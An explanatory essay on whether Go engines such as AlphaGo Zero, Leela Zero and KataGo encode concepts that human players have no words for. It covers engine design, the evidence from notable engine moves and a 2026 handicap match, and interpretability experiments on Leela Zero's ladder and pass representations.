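# Looking for concepts in a Go engine that human players have no words for

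## Go, its vocabulary, and what an unnamed concept in a Go engine would be

Go is a two-player board game that people in East Asia have played for well over two thousand years. Its players have developed a large technical vocabulary for the patterns and situations that recur on the board. Since 2016 the strongest players have been computer programs, usually called engines. The best engines learned mainly by playing against themselves, with few or no human games to copy and no human terms in the training data. These engines store what they have learned as numbers in a neural network, and some of those numbers may encode ideas that Go players have no word for. Whether they do, and how to find out, are open questions in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

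### The game and its terms

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures it, and all its stones leave the board. Most rule sets forbid filling the last liberty of one's own chain unless the move captures something, and all of them restrict moves that would repeat an earlier position. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts the points it has surrounded plus, depending on the rule set, either its own stones on the board or the stones it has captured. White adds a fixed bonus, the komi, for having moved second, and the higher total wins.

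A chain with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, enclosed by stones of one colour. Two separate eyes make a group permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. In a ladder, one player repeatedly puts a chain in atari from alternating sides, and the other extends it each time to gain a liberty. The chain zigzags across the board until it reaches the edge or a stone that decides the outcome. A ko is a position where the players could capture and recapture one stone forever. The rule against repetition requires the player who has just lost the stone to play elsewhere before recapturing.

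The remaining terms are looser. Sente is the initiative. A move is sente if the opponent has to answer it, so the player who made it also chooses where to play next. A joseki is an established sequence of moves in a corner that players regard as fair to both sides. Shape is how efficiently a few stones of one colour work together, and players speak of good and bad shape. Influence is the effect that strong stones have on later fights in the open area they face and on who ends up with the territory there.

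A programmer can write a rule for atari in a few lines of code, by counting liberties, but nobody has a comparable rule for sente. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, faced this problem when they compared players' comments on games with the insides of two Go networks. They wrote rules for eyes, ladders, cuts (moves that separate two groups) and walls (four adjacent stones of one colour in a row), and warned that such definitions may not match players' intuitions. They did not attempt rules for sente or influence, words that players learn from examples and correction. In one comment they reproduce, a reviewer calls a white move bad shape because a solid defence would have left Black no weaknesses to exploit and no sente moves. The reviewer explains one loose term, bad shape, with another, sente, and a student who reads a few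 hundred such comments begins to use both correctly.

If researchers compare an engine's internals only with terms that have a rule, then good shape, one of the most common ideas in Go teaching, will look like an unnamed concept.

### How an engine of the AlphaGo Zero type works

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a Go engine from DeepMind. The open-source engines Leela Zero and KataGo, which outsiders can use for this kind of research, follow the same general design.

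The input to AlphaGo Zero's network is a stack of 17 sheets, each a 19 by 19 grid of zeros and ones. Eight sheets mark the stones of the player to move, now and at the seven preceding time steps. Eight more do the same for the opponent, and the last gives the colour to play. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, the history and colour sheets are included because the current stones alone do not show which moves the repetition rule forbids or who receives the komi. No sheet marks liberties, eyes or ladders, so if the network represents these at all, it derives them from the stones.

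The input then passes through a tower of layers. The first is a convolution with 256 filters, which computes 256 numbers at every point from a small neighbourhood around it, using the same filters everywhere on the board. Nineteen residual blocks follow, or 39 in the larger version. Each block computes a correction to the numbers it receives and adds it to them, so the tower repeatedly revises a single description of the position. Each block contains two convolutions, and each convolution reaches one point further in every direction. Information therefore needs about nine blocks to cross the board, so a network could judge a long ladder correctly only fairly deep in the tower.

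The network splits at the top into two outputs, which Silver and colleagues write as (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position with its history. The policy p gives a probability for every possible move, including a pass. The value v is an estimate of who will win.

The engine chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time, rather than simply playing the policy's favourite. For each move a considered in a position s, the search stores the policy's probability P(s, a), the number of visits N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions reached through that move. Every simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N). A move that the policy rates highly is therefore tried early, and its measured value Q counts for more as its visits increase. When a simulation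 reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search uses the result to update the averages along the path. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move of its training games, then chose the move according to how often the search had visited each candidate.

Training starts from a network with random weights. The engine plays games against itself and stores, for each position, the search's move probabilities π and the eventual winner z (+1 or −1, from the point of view of the player to move). The training procedure then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

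l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises a policy that differs from the search's choices, and the third keeps the weights small. The search usually picks better moves than the bare policy, so the network improves by imitating it, which makes the next round of searches stronger. The smaller version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, and the larger one played 29 million in about 40 days. Training used no human games or joseki. An idea, named or unnamed, gets into the network only if it helps to predict the search's moves or the winner.

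Tree search also complicates the question, because a brilliant move may come from calculation, with no special idea behind it. Silver and colleagues rated the complete engine at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of winning. They rated the bare network, playing the policy's top move without search, at 3,055. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the related chess engine AlphaZero, lists three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. Only the last two would count as concepts. The line between calculation and concept shifts during training, though, because the network learns from the results of search. It may later produce without search a result that took 1,600 simulations early in training.

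### Activations, features and concepts

A layer's activation is the set of numbers the network computes at that layer for one input. In AlphaGo Zero's tower, the activation has 256 numbers for each of the board's 361 points, or 92,416 in total. These numbers also form 256 separate 19-by-19 grids, called channels.

Single channels need not mean anything by themselves, so researchers usually look for directions. A direction v is a list of weights, one per channel. The inner product of these weights with the numbers a(x) at a point x gives that point's score:

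score(x) = v₁a₁(x) + v₂a₂(x) + … + v₂₅₆a₂₅₆(x)

If a direction scored high on every stone in atari and low everywhere else, we would say that the network represents atari with that direction. For chess, Schut and colleagues use a longer vector, with a separate weight for every channel on every square, which gives one score for the whole position. In Go, a vector of that form would need separate weights for the same small shape in each of the four corners, so using the same weights at every point is more natural for local patterns.

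All of this assumes that networks store ideas as directions. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but defend it because researchers have used it to extract a wide range of ideas from many networks. They acknowledge that they may miss anything a network stores in a nonlinear form.

A feature is a property of positions that the network represents, usually by a direction. It can be as trivial as "there is a black stone here." A concept is a feature that carries reusable knowledge, which means it applies to many positions and helps to choose moves. This definition follows Schut and colleagues, who call a concept a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because someone can use it for a task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. They test for this by teaching. Another player or network should be able to learn a concept from examples and then do better on new positions,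 just as a person who has learned what a beak is can use it to pick out birds she has never seen.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) calls for researchers to coin new words for what they find in machines, and observes that useful words are neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would almost never be used, and a word like "thing" conveys next to nothing. As a concept in a Go engine, a feature that responds to one exact whole-board position would be too specific, and "this is a good move" would be too general.

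An unnamed concept is one that the engine uses to choose moves or judge positions and that Go players have no established term for.

### Two overlapping bodies of knowledge

Most discussion of the subject starts from a picture by Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim told a machine-learning conference that people and machines represent some of the same things but that each also represents things the other does not, and she placed AlphaGo's famous move 37 against Lee Sedol on the machine's side. Schut and colleagues draw this as two overlapping circles, H for what people know and M for what a machine knows. The overlap is M∩H, what only people know is H−M, and what only the machine knows is M−H.

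In Go, atari surely belongs to the overlap between human concepts (H) and machine concepts (M). The trick play, a move that loses against the right answer but that a human opponent will probably answer wrongly, plausibly belongs to H−M, the concepts only humans have. Self-play gives an engine little reason to represent trick plays, because its opponent is always its equal. For M−H, the concepts only the machine has, Kim (2023) offers an analogy from her own language in *Alignment and Interpretability*. The Korean word *jeong* means an affection that grows over time, somewhere between liking and love, and a foreigner needs a good deal of Korean culture explained before the word makes sense.

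The circles are a helpful start, but their edges are too sharp. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would, on careful inspection, differ between people and machines. For example, some eyes that any player would recognise might score low on an engine's direction for eyes. H also includes concepts outside the vocabulary of Go, because a professional can recognise a pattern and play on it for years without having a name for it. M−H includes two very different things, new reasoning over known ideas and ideas that nobody has. Schut and colleagues call both "super-human knowledge" for simplicity.

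### Five readings of one invented feature

Suppose that researchers find a direction in the middle of a Go network and call it C. It scores high in certain corners where Black has a small enclosure of two stones and White has a stone close by on the side. Only about a third of such corners score high, and no Go term picks out that third. (C is invented, but a real search produces candidates that look much like this.)

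Saying that C is beyond human vocabulary could mean that it is an unnamed combination of known ideas, or that it weights known ideas differently than players do. It could also be an idea that people lack but could learn, or one that they could not learn. Before considering these possibilities, a researcher has to rule out that C has no content about Go.

Networks need internal bookkeeping, and researchers have found some in Leela Zero. A convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so the network needs some way to register where the edge of the board is. C might be part of a mechanism that marks corners and happens to respond to nearby stones as well. One check is to alter a stone or two so that the fight in the corner has a different result but the outline stays nearly the same. C's score should change if it represents a concept about the fight, but not if it marks corners. Another check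 is to rotate the board. The rules of Go are the same in all four corners, so a direction that responds to the shape in only one of them is suspect, though a network might conceivably store one concept as four separate directions. A third check is to train a second, weaker network on the high-scoring corners and the engine's choices there. If C is bookkeeping, this should help the weaker network no more than training on random positions from the engine's games. This is more informative than erasing C and seeing whether the engine's moves change, since removing a corner marker could spoil the moves too.

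Even if C passes, it may be a combination of named ideas. Perhaps it scores high exactly when Black's corner lacks a second eye, a ladder in that direction works for White, and White is to move. To find out, researchers would label a few thousand corners for the named ideas, fit a formula that predicts C's score from the labels, and test it on fresh corners. The formula has to be short, because one with two hundred clauses could fit almost anything. If a short formula predicts C nearly perfectly, and the engine plays the same moves when the formula's output replaces C, there is nothing left for a new idea to explain. Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words always suffice, since one can describe the new in terms of the old. They grant that a description may always be possible, though it may be long, and answer that people who had no word for a house would find it cumbersome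 to talk about houses and could not go on to form "houseboat". That is a good reason to coin a word for C, but it means accepting that players already had the knowledge, or at least all its parts.

C might instead combine familiar ideas but weight them differently than players do. For example, it might add up Black's corner territory and outside influence, and give territory more weight than a professional would. In chess, Schut and colleagues conjecture that AlphaZero differs from grandmasters partly by giving less weight to material and more to space and piece activity, all of which are familiar ideas. The formula test cannot separate this case from an unnamed combination, because named ideas predict C in both. Players who lack a name for a combination have never thought of grouping these corners together, whereas players who only weight the ideas differently already describe each corner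 in the terms that make up C but disagree with the engine about who stands better. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human experts' moves, so one could estimate how much each named idea contributes to the judgements of that network and of the self-taught one. If the same ideas matter to both but in different proportions, players need to weigh those ideas differently but don't need a new word.

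C begins to look like an idea that people lack when no short formula over named ideas predicts it and when erasing it changes the engine's play in these corners far more than elsewhere. Even then, C could turn out to be a kind of good shape that any professional would recognise, because automatic labels leave out ideas such as sente and good shape, which have no rule. Professionals therefore need to be asked whether they recognise C. If they do not, the next step is to teach it. Strong players study examples of C with the engine's continuations and then choose moves in corners they have not seen. They should agree with the engine more often than before, and more often than players who studied other strong engine moves for the same amount of time. Whether they succeed depends on how strong they already are. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's notion of proximity, the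 range between what a learner can do alone and with help. An idea may be within reach of a top professional but not of a good amateur, which is why Schut and colleagues went to elite grandmasters for their chess study.

A concept that people could not learn would look the same in the engine as one they could. A second network would learn it from the examples and play better in new corners of the same kind, while players who studied the same examples would not improve. C might, for instance, condense the results of millions of long corner fights into one number that corresponds to nothing a person can see on the board or work out during a game. Kim mentions that the chess study included concepts that none of the experts learned. But such a failure is weak evidence that people cannot learn a concept. The grandmasters saw four puzzles per concept at each stage, and Schut and colleagues say only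 that one concept the grandmasters did not learn may be inherently difficult and may need more examples. A study could show at most that certain players did not learn C from a certain number of examples in a certain number of hours.

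## What the engines' play suggests, and why moves alone cannot settle it

Nobody has found feature C in a real engine, but engines have played real moves that made people suspect something like it.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaGo Zero, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview with David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team. He recalls that players learn from a young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some of those watching thought the operator had made a mistake. Players usually object that a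 higher shoulder hit gives the opponent too much territory underneath. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in 10,000. A professional quoted by Google Arts & Culture says the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. That is plausible, because AlphaGo's policy network was first trained to predict human experts' moves and so could assign a probability to any move. If so, the figure only measures how unlikely the move was under a model of human play, and doesn't explain why AlphaGo chose it. The reason could lie in the policy network's later training by self-play, the separate network that estimated the winner, or the tree search.

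Google gives the same figure, one in 10,000, for the move that won Lee Sedol his only victory, move 78 of the fourth game. Lee found it using ideas available to a human professional, so a move can be this improbable and this good without depending on a concept that people lack.

Silver regards move 37 as a new idea that came from outside human knowledge and has since become part of it. He may be right, but a concept has to apply to many positions, and one move in one game is not enough to show that this idea does.

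### New corner sequences and borrowed openings

A new move or sequence is better evidence when a program plays it repeatedly. Silver and colleagues recorded when five joseki (standard corner sequences) common among professionals first appeared during AlphaGo Zero's three days of training, and which corner sequences the program played most often at different stages. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours it most often played a form of the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from both edges. Professionals play that joseki too, but AlphaGo Zero later preferred a new variation. Silver says in the interview that the program also replaced other human joseki with its own, and that professionals now study the replacements and use them in top-level games.

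A joseki's first appearance in a run of millions of games means little, because a sequence can turn up once by accident. How often the program played each joseki matters more. If the program played one regularly for hours of training and then largely abandoned it, it had probably learned something that worked better in games against itself.

Still, a joseki is a sequence of moves, and players who did not know a new one may well have known every idea that makes it work. Professionals were inventing joseki long before there were engines, and nobody counted each one as a new concept.

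Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders only late in training, although they are among the first things human players learn. This could mean that its knowledge is organised differently from ours, but it could also be a by-product of the network's design, which carries information across the board only slowly.

Professionals also learned something more general from the engines than the patterns people expected them to copy, according to Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom the blogger Frank Lantz interviewed in 2026. The main lesson was that a player can break off almost any pattern early if the rest of the board makes another move more urgent. An opponent who answers each pattern in the standard way can then end up with a bad overall position.

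That lesson is more plausibly a concept than any single joseki is, because it is much more general. But Go players already had a word, *tenuki*, for leaving a local exchange to play elsewhere. The engines seem to have changed players' view of how often this is a good idea.

### How far ahead the engines are

The best recent measure of the gap between engines and people is a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026 between KataGo and Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin took a two-stone handicap, starting with two black stones on the board, and KataGo, as White, received only half a point of komi. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) puts this head start at 18.5 points, or an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning. Shin chose the handicap himself. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that he thought people could not beat an engine in an even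 game and that three stones would make him the favourite.

Shin Jin-seo resigned the first game against KataGo on 17 July after 245 moves. He won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July and the third by 11.5 points on 21 July, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

Three games are a small sample, and the conditions favoured Shin. He had five hours for each game, whereas KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that this was enough for KataGo to examine 26,000 variations. Morse believes that the organisers had also turned down some of the settings that make KataGo more aggressive when it gives a handicap. He says that another engine, FineArt, gives professionals two stones in casual online games at a minute a move and wins about 90 per cent of the time. Shin said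 afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently at this handicap. Two stones therefore looks like roughly the right handicap for the best human player with plenty of time, and too small for most other professionals.

The professional Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that even three stones would have been difficult if players had not spent ten years learning from engines. If he is right, the gap in 2026 is what remains after professionals have absorbed the easiest lessons.

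The engines' advantage also seems to consist of very small gains. Morse says people usually lose to engines by slowly accumulating errors worth perhaps a fifth of a point each. In the third game Shin gave up only seven points of his head start, some of them deliberately, to simplify the position. Such losses look more like the result of slightly faulty judgement than of a missing great idea, but a missing idea that mattered a little in many positions would produce the same pattern.

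### Calculation or knowledge

Engines play far better than people, but that doesn't prove they have concepts people lack. Their advantage could come from calculation, or from better use of ideas that people already have. One way to isolate the effect of calculation is to turn off the search and see how well the network plays on its own.

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating falls by more than 2,000 points, to 3,055. That makes it about as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which Silver and colleagues rated at 3,144 in the same tournament. They rated the version that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739. At those ratings, that version would beat AlphaGo Zero without search in about 98 games out of 100.

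This is strong evidence that AlphaGo Zero needed calculation to be superhuman, but not that its strength came only from calculation. The bare network played the move its policy rated highest, without using its estimate of who would win. That estimate can affect the choice of move only if something compares the positions that different moves lead to, which is what the search does. A network might therefore judge positions better than any professional and still score poorly in a test like this.

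How well a search plays also depends on the quality of the network. Silver and colleagues trained four networks of different designs on the same self-play games and ran each with AlphaGo Zero's search for five seconds a move. Switching from AlphaGo Lee's older design to residual blocks added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more, partly because the combined network ran more efficiently. Much of the total gain must have come from better predictions, because the search method stayed the same.

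Silver and colleagues also trained a network to predict human moves, using games from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network of the same size, getting 54.3 per cent of them right against 49.0 per cent. Yet within 24 hours of starting its training, the self-taught player beat the one trained on human games. Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that the self-taught player, AlphaGo Zero, may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

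Since the two players had the same network design, the contest points to a difference in what they had learned. But amateurs played the KGS games, and a network trained to copy them also copies their mistakes. A player could beat such a network without using any idea that a top professional lacks. The self-taught network's top-ranked move also matched the professional's move about half the time, so their choices overlapped considerably.

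Morse thinks that Shin's reading, or working out of sequences in his head, was at least as good as KataGo's in all three games. Shin's difficulty was in judging the positions those sequences led to. He might find two quite different continuations that each left him ahead by about eight points, and have no reliable way to tell which was better. Morse says KataGo is far more accurate at that.

This is one teacher's view, and he could only infer the engine's reading from its play. But it fits the experiments with different networks, where better predictions made the same search much stronger. Together they make it unlikely that calculation accounts for the whole gap. The rest could be known ideas used better or knowledge that people lack.

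### Explaining the moves afterwards

People usually explain an engine's surprising moves in words they already had. They can describe move 37 as a shoulder hit one line too high, which gives up territory for influence, and Silver says that players now consider such a move reasonable. When AlphaGo was ahead, it sometimes played moves that looked slack, giving away points for nothing. Lantz recalls the explanation that it was maximising its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. That explanation involves a different aim but no new idea about the board. KataGo also takes its estimate of the score into account, and according to Morse it no longer plays slack moves.

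Sometimes an engine's move is unfamiliar because it is not especially good. Early in the first game against Shin, KataGo approached a corner from three spaces away, which people rarely do. Shin told Son that this was perhaps "about a one-point mistake", but that it had made a month of preparation useless. Morse thought the move resembled those that KataGo's handicap setting produces to confuse a weaker opponent.

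Morse also says that strong players judge a whole position by counting the territory, estimating how many more points their better-placed stones should bring in, and adding the two. He thinks an engine's win rate reflects the same scale without their errors of judgement. This is very close to the view that engines use known ideas but weight them differently.

People can explain engine moves easily, which gives that idea some support. If engines relied on many concepts foreign to Go players, more of their moves would probably stay baffling even after professionals had studied the continuations. Morse saw surprising moves in the 2026 match, but nothing that would open up a new realm of play for humans.

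The support is limited, because people can stretch loose terms such as "influence" and "good shape" to cover almost any move that turns out well, and the person explaining already knows the engine's verdict. Such explanations can also be wrong. Morse once studied a game that KataGo had played against itself and concluded that one side had overlooked a tesuji, a clever tactical move, some 50 moves ahead. The engine's data from the game showed that it had not missed the tesuji, but had played into that line as the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

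A fairer check is whether an explanation also works on positions its author has not seen. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) automates this, mainly for chess. A language model writes small yes-or-no tests of a position, such as whether the player to move is ahead in material, and the method keeps those that are true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. It explains a move by the tests that are true after it but false after a weaker alternative. Press and Golubev then check the explanations on new positions, including similar positions where the advantage is gone. A perfect explanation would score 1, and the best language model averaged 0.296.

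Much of the shortfall came from difficulty in choosing the right test, so it does not show that the engine's reasons lie outside familiar chess ideas. When Press and Golubev used the answers to pick the best explanation from those of all eight models, the average rose to 0.660. The same method finds tests for Go without further tuning. Even a perfect score would not show how the engine chose its move, and Press and Golubev say they do not measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning.

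The second game of Shin's match shows why moves are poor evidence of the knowledge behind them. KataGo invaded a corner at the 3-3 point, and Shin steered the game into what IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* calls the "AlphaGo joseki". Professionals have studied this long, intricate sequence since engines made it popular. Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, and by the end it had settled about a quarter of the board. Morse says Shin had memorised the answers from KataGo beforehand. Nobody could tell from the record of that corner alone which player had worked out the moves and which had remembered them.

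## Reading the activations of a Go network

With an open-source engine, researchers can inspect every number the network computes to choose a move, and change some of them to see the effect. Nobody could check in the same way whether Shin was remembering or calculating. DeepMind has not released the networks of AlphaGo or AlphaGo Zero, so in practice researchers choose between Leela Zero and KataGo.

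### Leela Zero or KataGo

The project page of *Leela Zero* describes the engine as a fairly faithful copy of AlphaGo Zero, with no human-provided knowledge. The one change to the network is an extra input sheet. AlphaGo Zero marks the colour to play with a single sheet, all ones for Black and all zeros for White. Convolutions treat everything beyond the edge of the board as zeros, so the edge shows up in a sheet of ones but not in a sheet of zeros, which slightly favoured Black. Leela Zero has two colour sheets, one of which is always all ones. The rest of its input contains only the stones and their recent history, as in AlphaGo Zero.

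KataGo has more Go knowledge built in. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Haoxing Du, 2023) lists some of its hand-made inputs, including liberties, ko restrictions and whether a move would catch the opponent in a ladder. KataGo is also trained to predict more than the next move and the winner. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) mentions two of the extra targets, the opponent's next move and which player will own each point.

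These additions change what counts as a discovery. A ladder channel in KataGo's first layers may be little more than a copy of an input sheet, whereas Leela Zero would have had to compute one from the stones. Similarly, a researcher should expect to find a territory feature inside KataGo, because it was trained to produce an ownership output, which rates each point from −1 for White to +1 for Black. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) takes its map of territory directly from that output. Leela Zero has no such output, so the comparable map had to come from playing a position out 200 times and averaging the results.

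KataGo's hand-made inputs matter less when looking for unnamed concepts, because people can't program in an idea they don't have. The inputs do make it easier for a candidate concept to be a simple combination of them. KataGo is probably quite a bit stronger than Leela Zero, and its training continues while Leela Zero's stopped in 2021, so it is more likely to have learned something beyond human knowledge. Du chose Leela Zero because she wanted to know how a network learns to read ladders unaided. She thought it would be interesting to see whether the two engines have similar mechanisms. A concept found in both would be more convincing than one found in only one of them.

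### Eight versions of every position

Du did this work as an intern at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. She used Leela Zero's most capable network, which has 40 residual blocks and 256 channels, without the tree search. To collect activations from such a network, a researcher feeds in a position with its history and saves the numbers after each block. Each block produces 92,416 numbers, so one position yields almost 3.7 million. At four bytes a number, a million positions would fill about 15 terabytes, so a large search must be limited to a few layers or a sample of points.

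The researcher has to record whose turn it is in each position, because the network represents stones as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, not as black or white. In KataGo, Wang and colleagues found that the sign of some activations changed with the player to move, so averaging positions where it is Black's turn with positions where it is White's could cancel out a real feature.

Orientation is a bigger problem. A Go board can face four ways, and each of those has a mirror image, so every position has eight equivalent versions. A convolution uses the same filters everywhere, so a network can recognise a pattern anywhere on the board, but it has to learn each rotated or mirrored version from games. Du compares this to image networks, which learn separate detectors for dogs' heads at different angles.

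A ladder can run in any of four diagonal directions, and Leela Zero evaluates all four about equally well, but with separate mechanisms. If feature C from the first section responded in only one corner, a researcher should look for counterparts in the other three before dismissing it. A search through positions in all orientations may also return the same idea several times under different channel numbers. By default, KataGo averages its policy over the board's symmetries, so the move probabilities that a user sees can blend several different internal computations.

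### Applying the policy head early

Researchers who study language models use a simple technique called the logit lens to see how a network's answer develops. They feed the activation from a middle layer into the network's output stage, skipping the layers in between. A logit is the raw score an option has before the network converts the scores into probabilities. Du did the same with Leela Zero, putting the activation after each block through the policy head, the few layers that turn the tower's output into move probabilities.

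In these readings, the outline of the board was recognisable from the first block. On the two boards Du shows, the points that stood out after layer 10 were already more or less the moves that the finished policy preferred. The readings were noisy, though, and did not become very similar to the final policy until after layer 30. Du measured the trend on 50 random positions from real games, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. There had been some reason to doubt that the method would work, because the policy head receives only the last block's output during training, and because Leela Zero replaces negative numbers in its running total with zero after every block, which standard language models do not do.

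The simplest explanation is that what the tower computes about a point tends to stay at that point, and what it holds in a channel tends to stay in that channel while later blocks refine it. Some channels only carry the positions of each player's stones from the bottom of the tower to the top. Channel 166 carries something close to the policy, and even after the first block it is active only at empty points.

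This makes single channels a more promising place to start in Leela Zero than in many other networks, but what a channel means at layer 8 may no longer hold at layer 30. Du found that a block sometimes wipes a channel by adding large negative numbers to it, after which the channel takes on a different role.

An early reading also may not be good enough to play with. A chess study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), tests this by applying the same technique to Leela Chess Zero, turning the network's input stage and each of its 15 layers into a player. The players compete in a tournament from 200 standard openings and also try to solve puzzles. A Go version could use the same tournament format, with ladders and life-and-death problems in place of the chess puzzles. It would show how deep in the tower each skill appears, which can't be learned from how closely two sets of probabilities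 match.

### Passing on the top edge, winning on a checkerboard

A pass is not played at any point on the board, so it has no obvious place in a network that stores information by point. Du found where Leela Zero represents passing by working backwards through the weights of the policy head.

The policy head first combines the 256 channels into two maps of the board. Both look like the policy, but one is shifted down by a row, which cuts off the bottom line of the board and leaves the map's top row free. The score for passing comes mainly from that free row. Some channels in the tower have the same shift, including channel 24, which contributes most to the shifted map. The shift keeps stones on the board's top line from interfering with the information about passing.

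The other map, which is not shifted, contributes weakly to the score for passing, and its third row from the bottom contributes more than any other part of it. This is odd, because good moves on that row don't make passing more attractive in Go. But if Du had read the weights correctly, Leela Zero should behave as though they did. To test this, she made up a position in which the policy favours moves on the third row from the bottom, and compared it with three equivalent versions that face other ways. The probabilities for moves on the board were essentially the same in all four, but the probability of passing was two to three times as high in the original.

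One artificial position is not much data, but the prediction could easily have failed, and it is hard to see how anyone would have found this quirk by watching Leela Zero play. The edge is a sensible place for storage because edge points matter less than most others in most games, but Du could not explain why the network does not use the corners, which matter even less. She also did not know how the network computes whether passing is good, or what the activity she often saw along the other edges represents.

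The estimate of who will win raises the same difficulty, since it too concerns the whole board. The value head combines the 256 channels into one map and uses it to estimate the winner. Du found that the points on the map that count in favour of the player to move form a checkerboard, and that the points that count against form another, offset by one column. Du knew of no explanation. Image networks are prone to such patterns when their layers skip or pool pixels, but Leela Zero's layers do neither.

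A channel that activates in a chessboard pattern provides the value head with only one piece of information, which player is ahead. That is an ordinary idea in Go, though the pattern looks very foreign because Go players have no use for a distinction between alternate points.

### Swapping activations to find out what matters for a ladder

So far Du had mostly looked at weights and activations. To show that a particular activation causes a particular judgement, she needed to change that activation. She chose the simplest question she could ask about ladders, which was how Leela Zero detects a ladder breaker. A ladder breaker is a stone the defender already has in the ladder's path, and it makes the ladder fail.

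Du built 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair had the start of the same ladder, with Black attacking and about to move, but only one had a breaker. The positions of the ladder and breaker varied, but all the ladders ran from upper right to lower left. She used only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much worse. Without a breaker, Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder an average log probability of −0.925, or a probability of 39.7 per cent. With a breaker, the average was −3.375, or 3.4 per cent.

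Du then used activation patching. She ran the network on the board with the breaker and saved its activations. Next she ran it on the board without the breaker, but overwrote some of the activations with the saved ones. If the overwritten numbers are what tells the network about the breaker, it should now treat a good ladder as a bad one. She measured how far this happened with the formula

effect = (L_patched − L_without) / (L_with − L_without)

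where each L is the log probability of the ladder move: on the patched run, on the board without a breaker, and on the board with one. An effect of 0 means that the swap changed nothing, and an effect of 100 per cent means that it reproduced the whole influence of the breaker.

The most striking result came from swapping channel 118 in layers 0 to 4, which had an effect of 79.9 per cent. If we treat the averages as a single pair, the full difference in log probability is −3.375 − (−0.925) = −2.45, and 79.9 per cent of that is about −1.96. The swap therefore lowers the log probability to about −0.925 − 1.96 = −2.88, which cuts Leela Zero's probability of continuing a working ladder from about 40 per cent to 5.6 per cent. Du changed 1,805 numbers, one for each board point in each of the five layers, out of nearly 3.7 million.

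The percentage depends on the scale. In plain probabilities, the same drop would be about 94 per cent of the difference. As a reader of Du's post noticed, some swaps could also have a negative effect, in which case the positive effects would add up to more than 100 per cent. The 79.9 per cent is therefore not a share of the network's ladder knowledge. It is more useful for comparing channels, and the runner-up, channel 244, had an effect of only 15.7 per cent.

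The judgement also forms very early. Information travels at most two points per block, so on Du's example board the breaker needs at least four layers to affect the ladder move. By layer 4, channel 118 already looked drastically different with and without the breaker. Du concluded that Leela Zero probably reads these ladders with a simple heuristic rather than playing them out internally. She did find a few channels that seemed to trace the ladder step by step, but her tests showed that they didn't matter for the decision.

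Channel 118 doesn't quite match the human concept of a ladder breaker. When Du moved one of the black stones so that there was no longer a ladder on the board, the policy changed completely, but channel 118 stayed nearly the same. To a player, a stone is a ladder breaker only if there is a ladder to break. The channel seems to respond to something about stones in a certain direction, whether or not there is a ladder, so other parts of the network must account for the ladder itself. Two of Du's colleagues, Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, found what appear to be similar channels for the other three directions.

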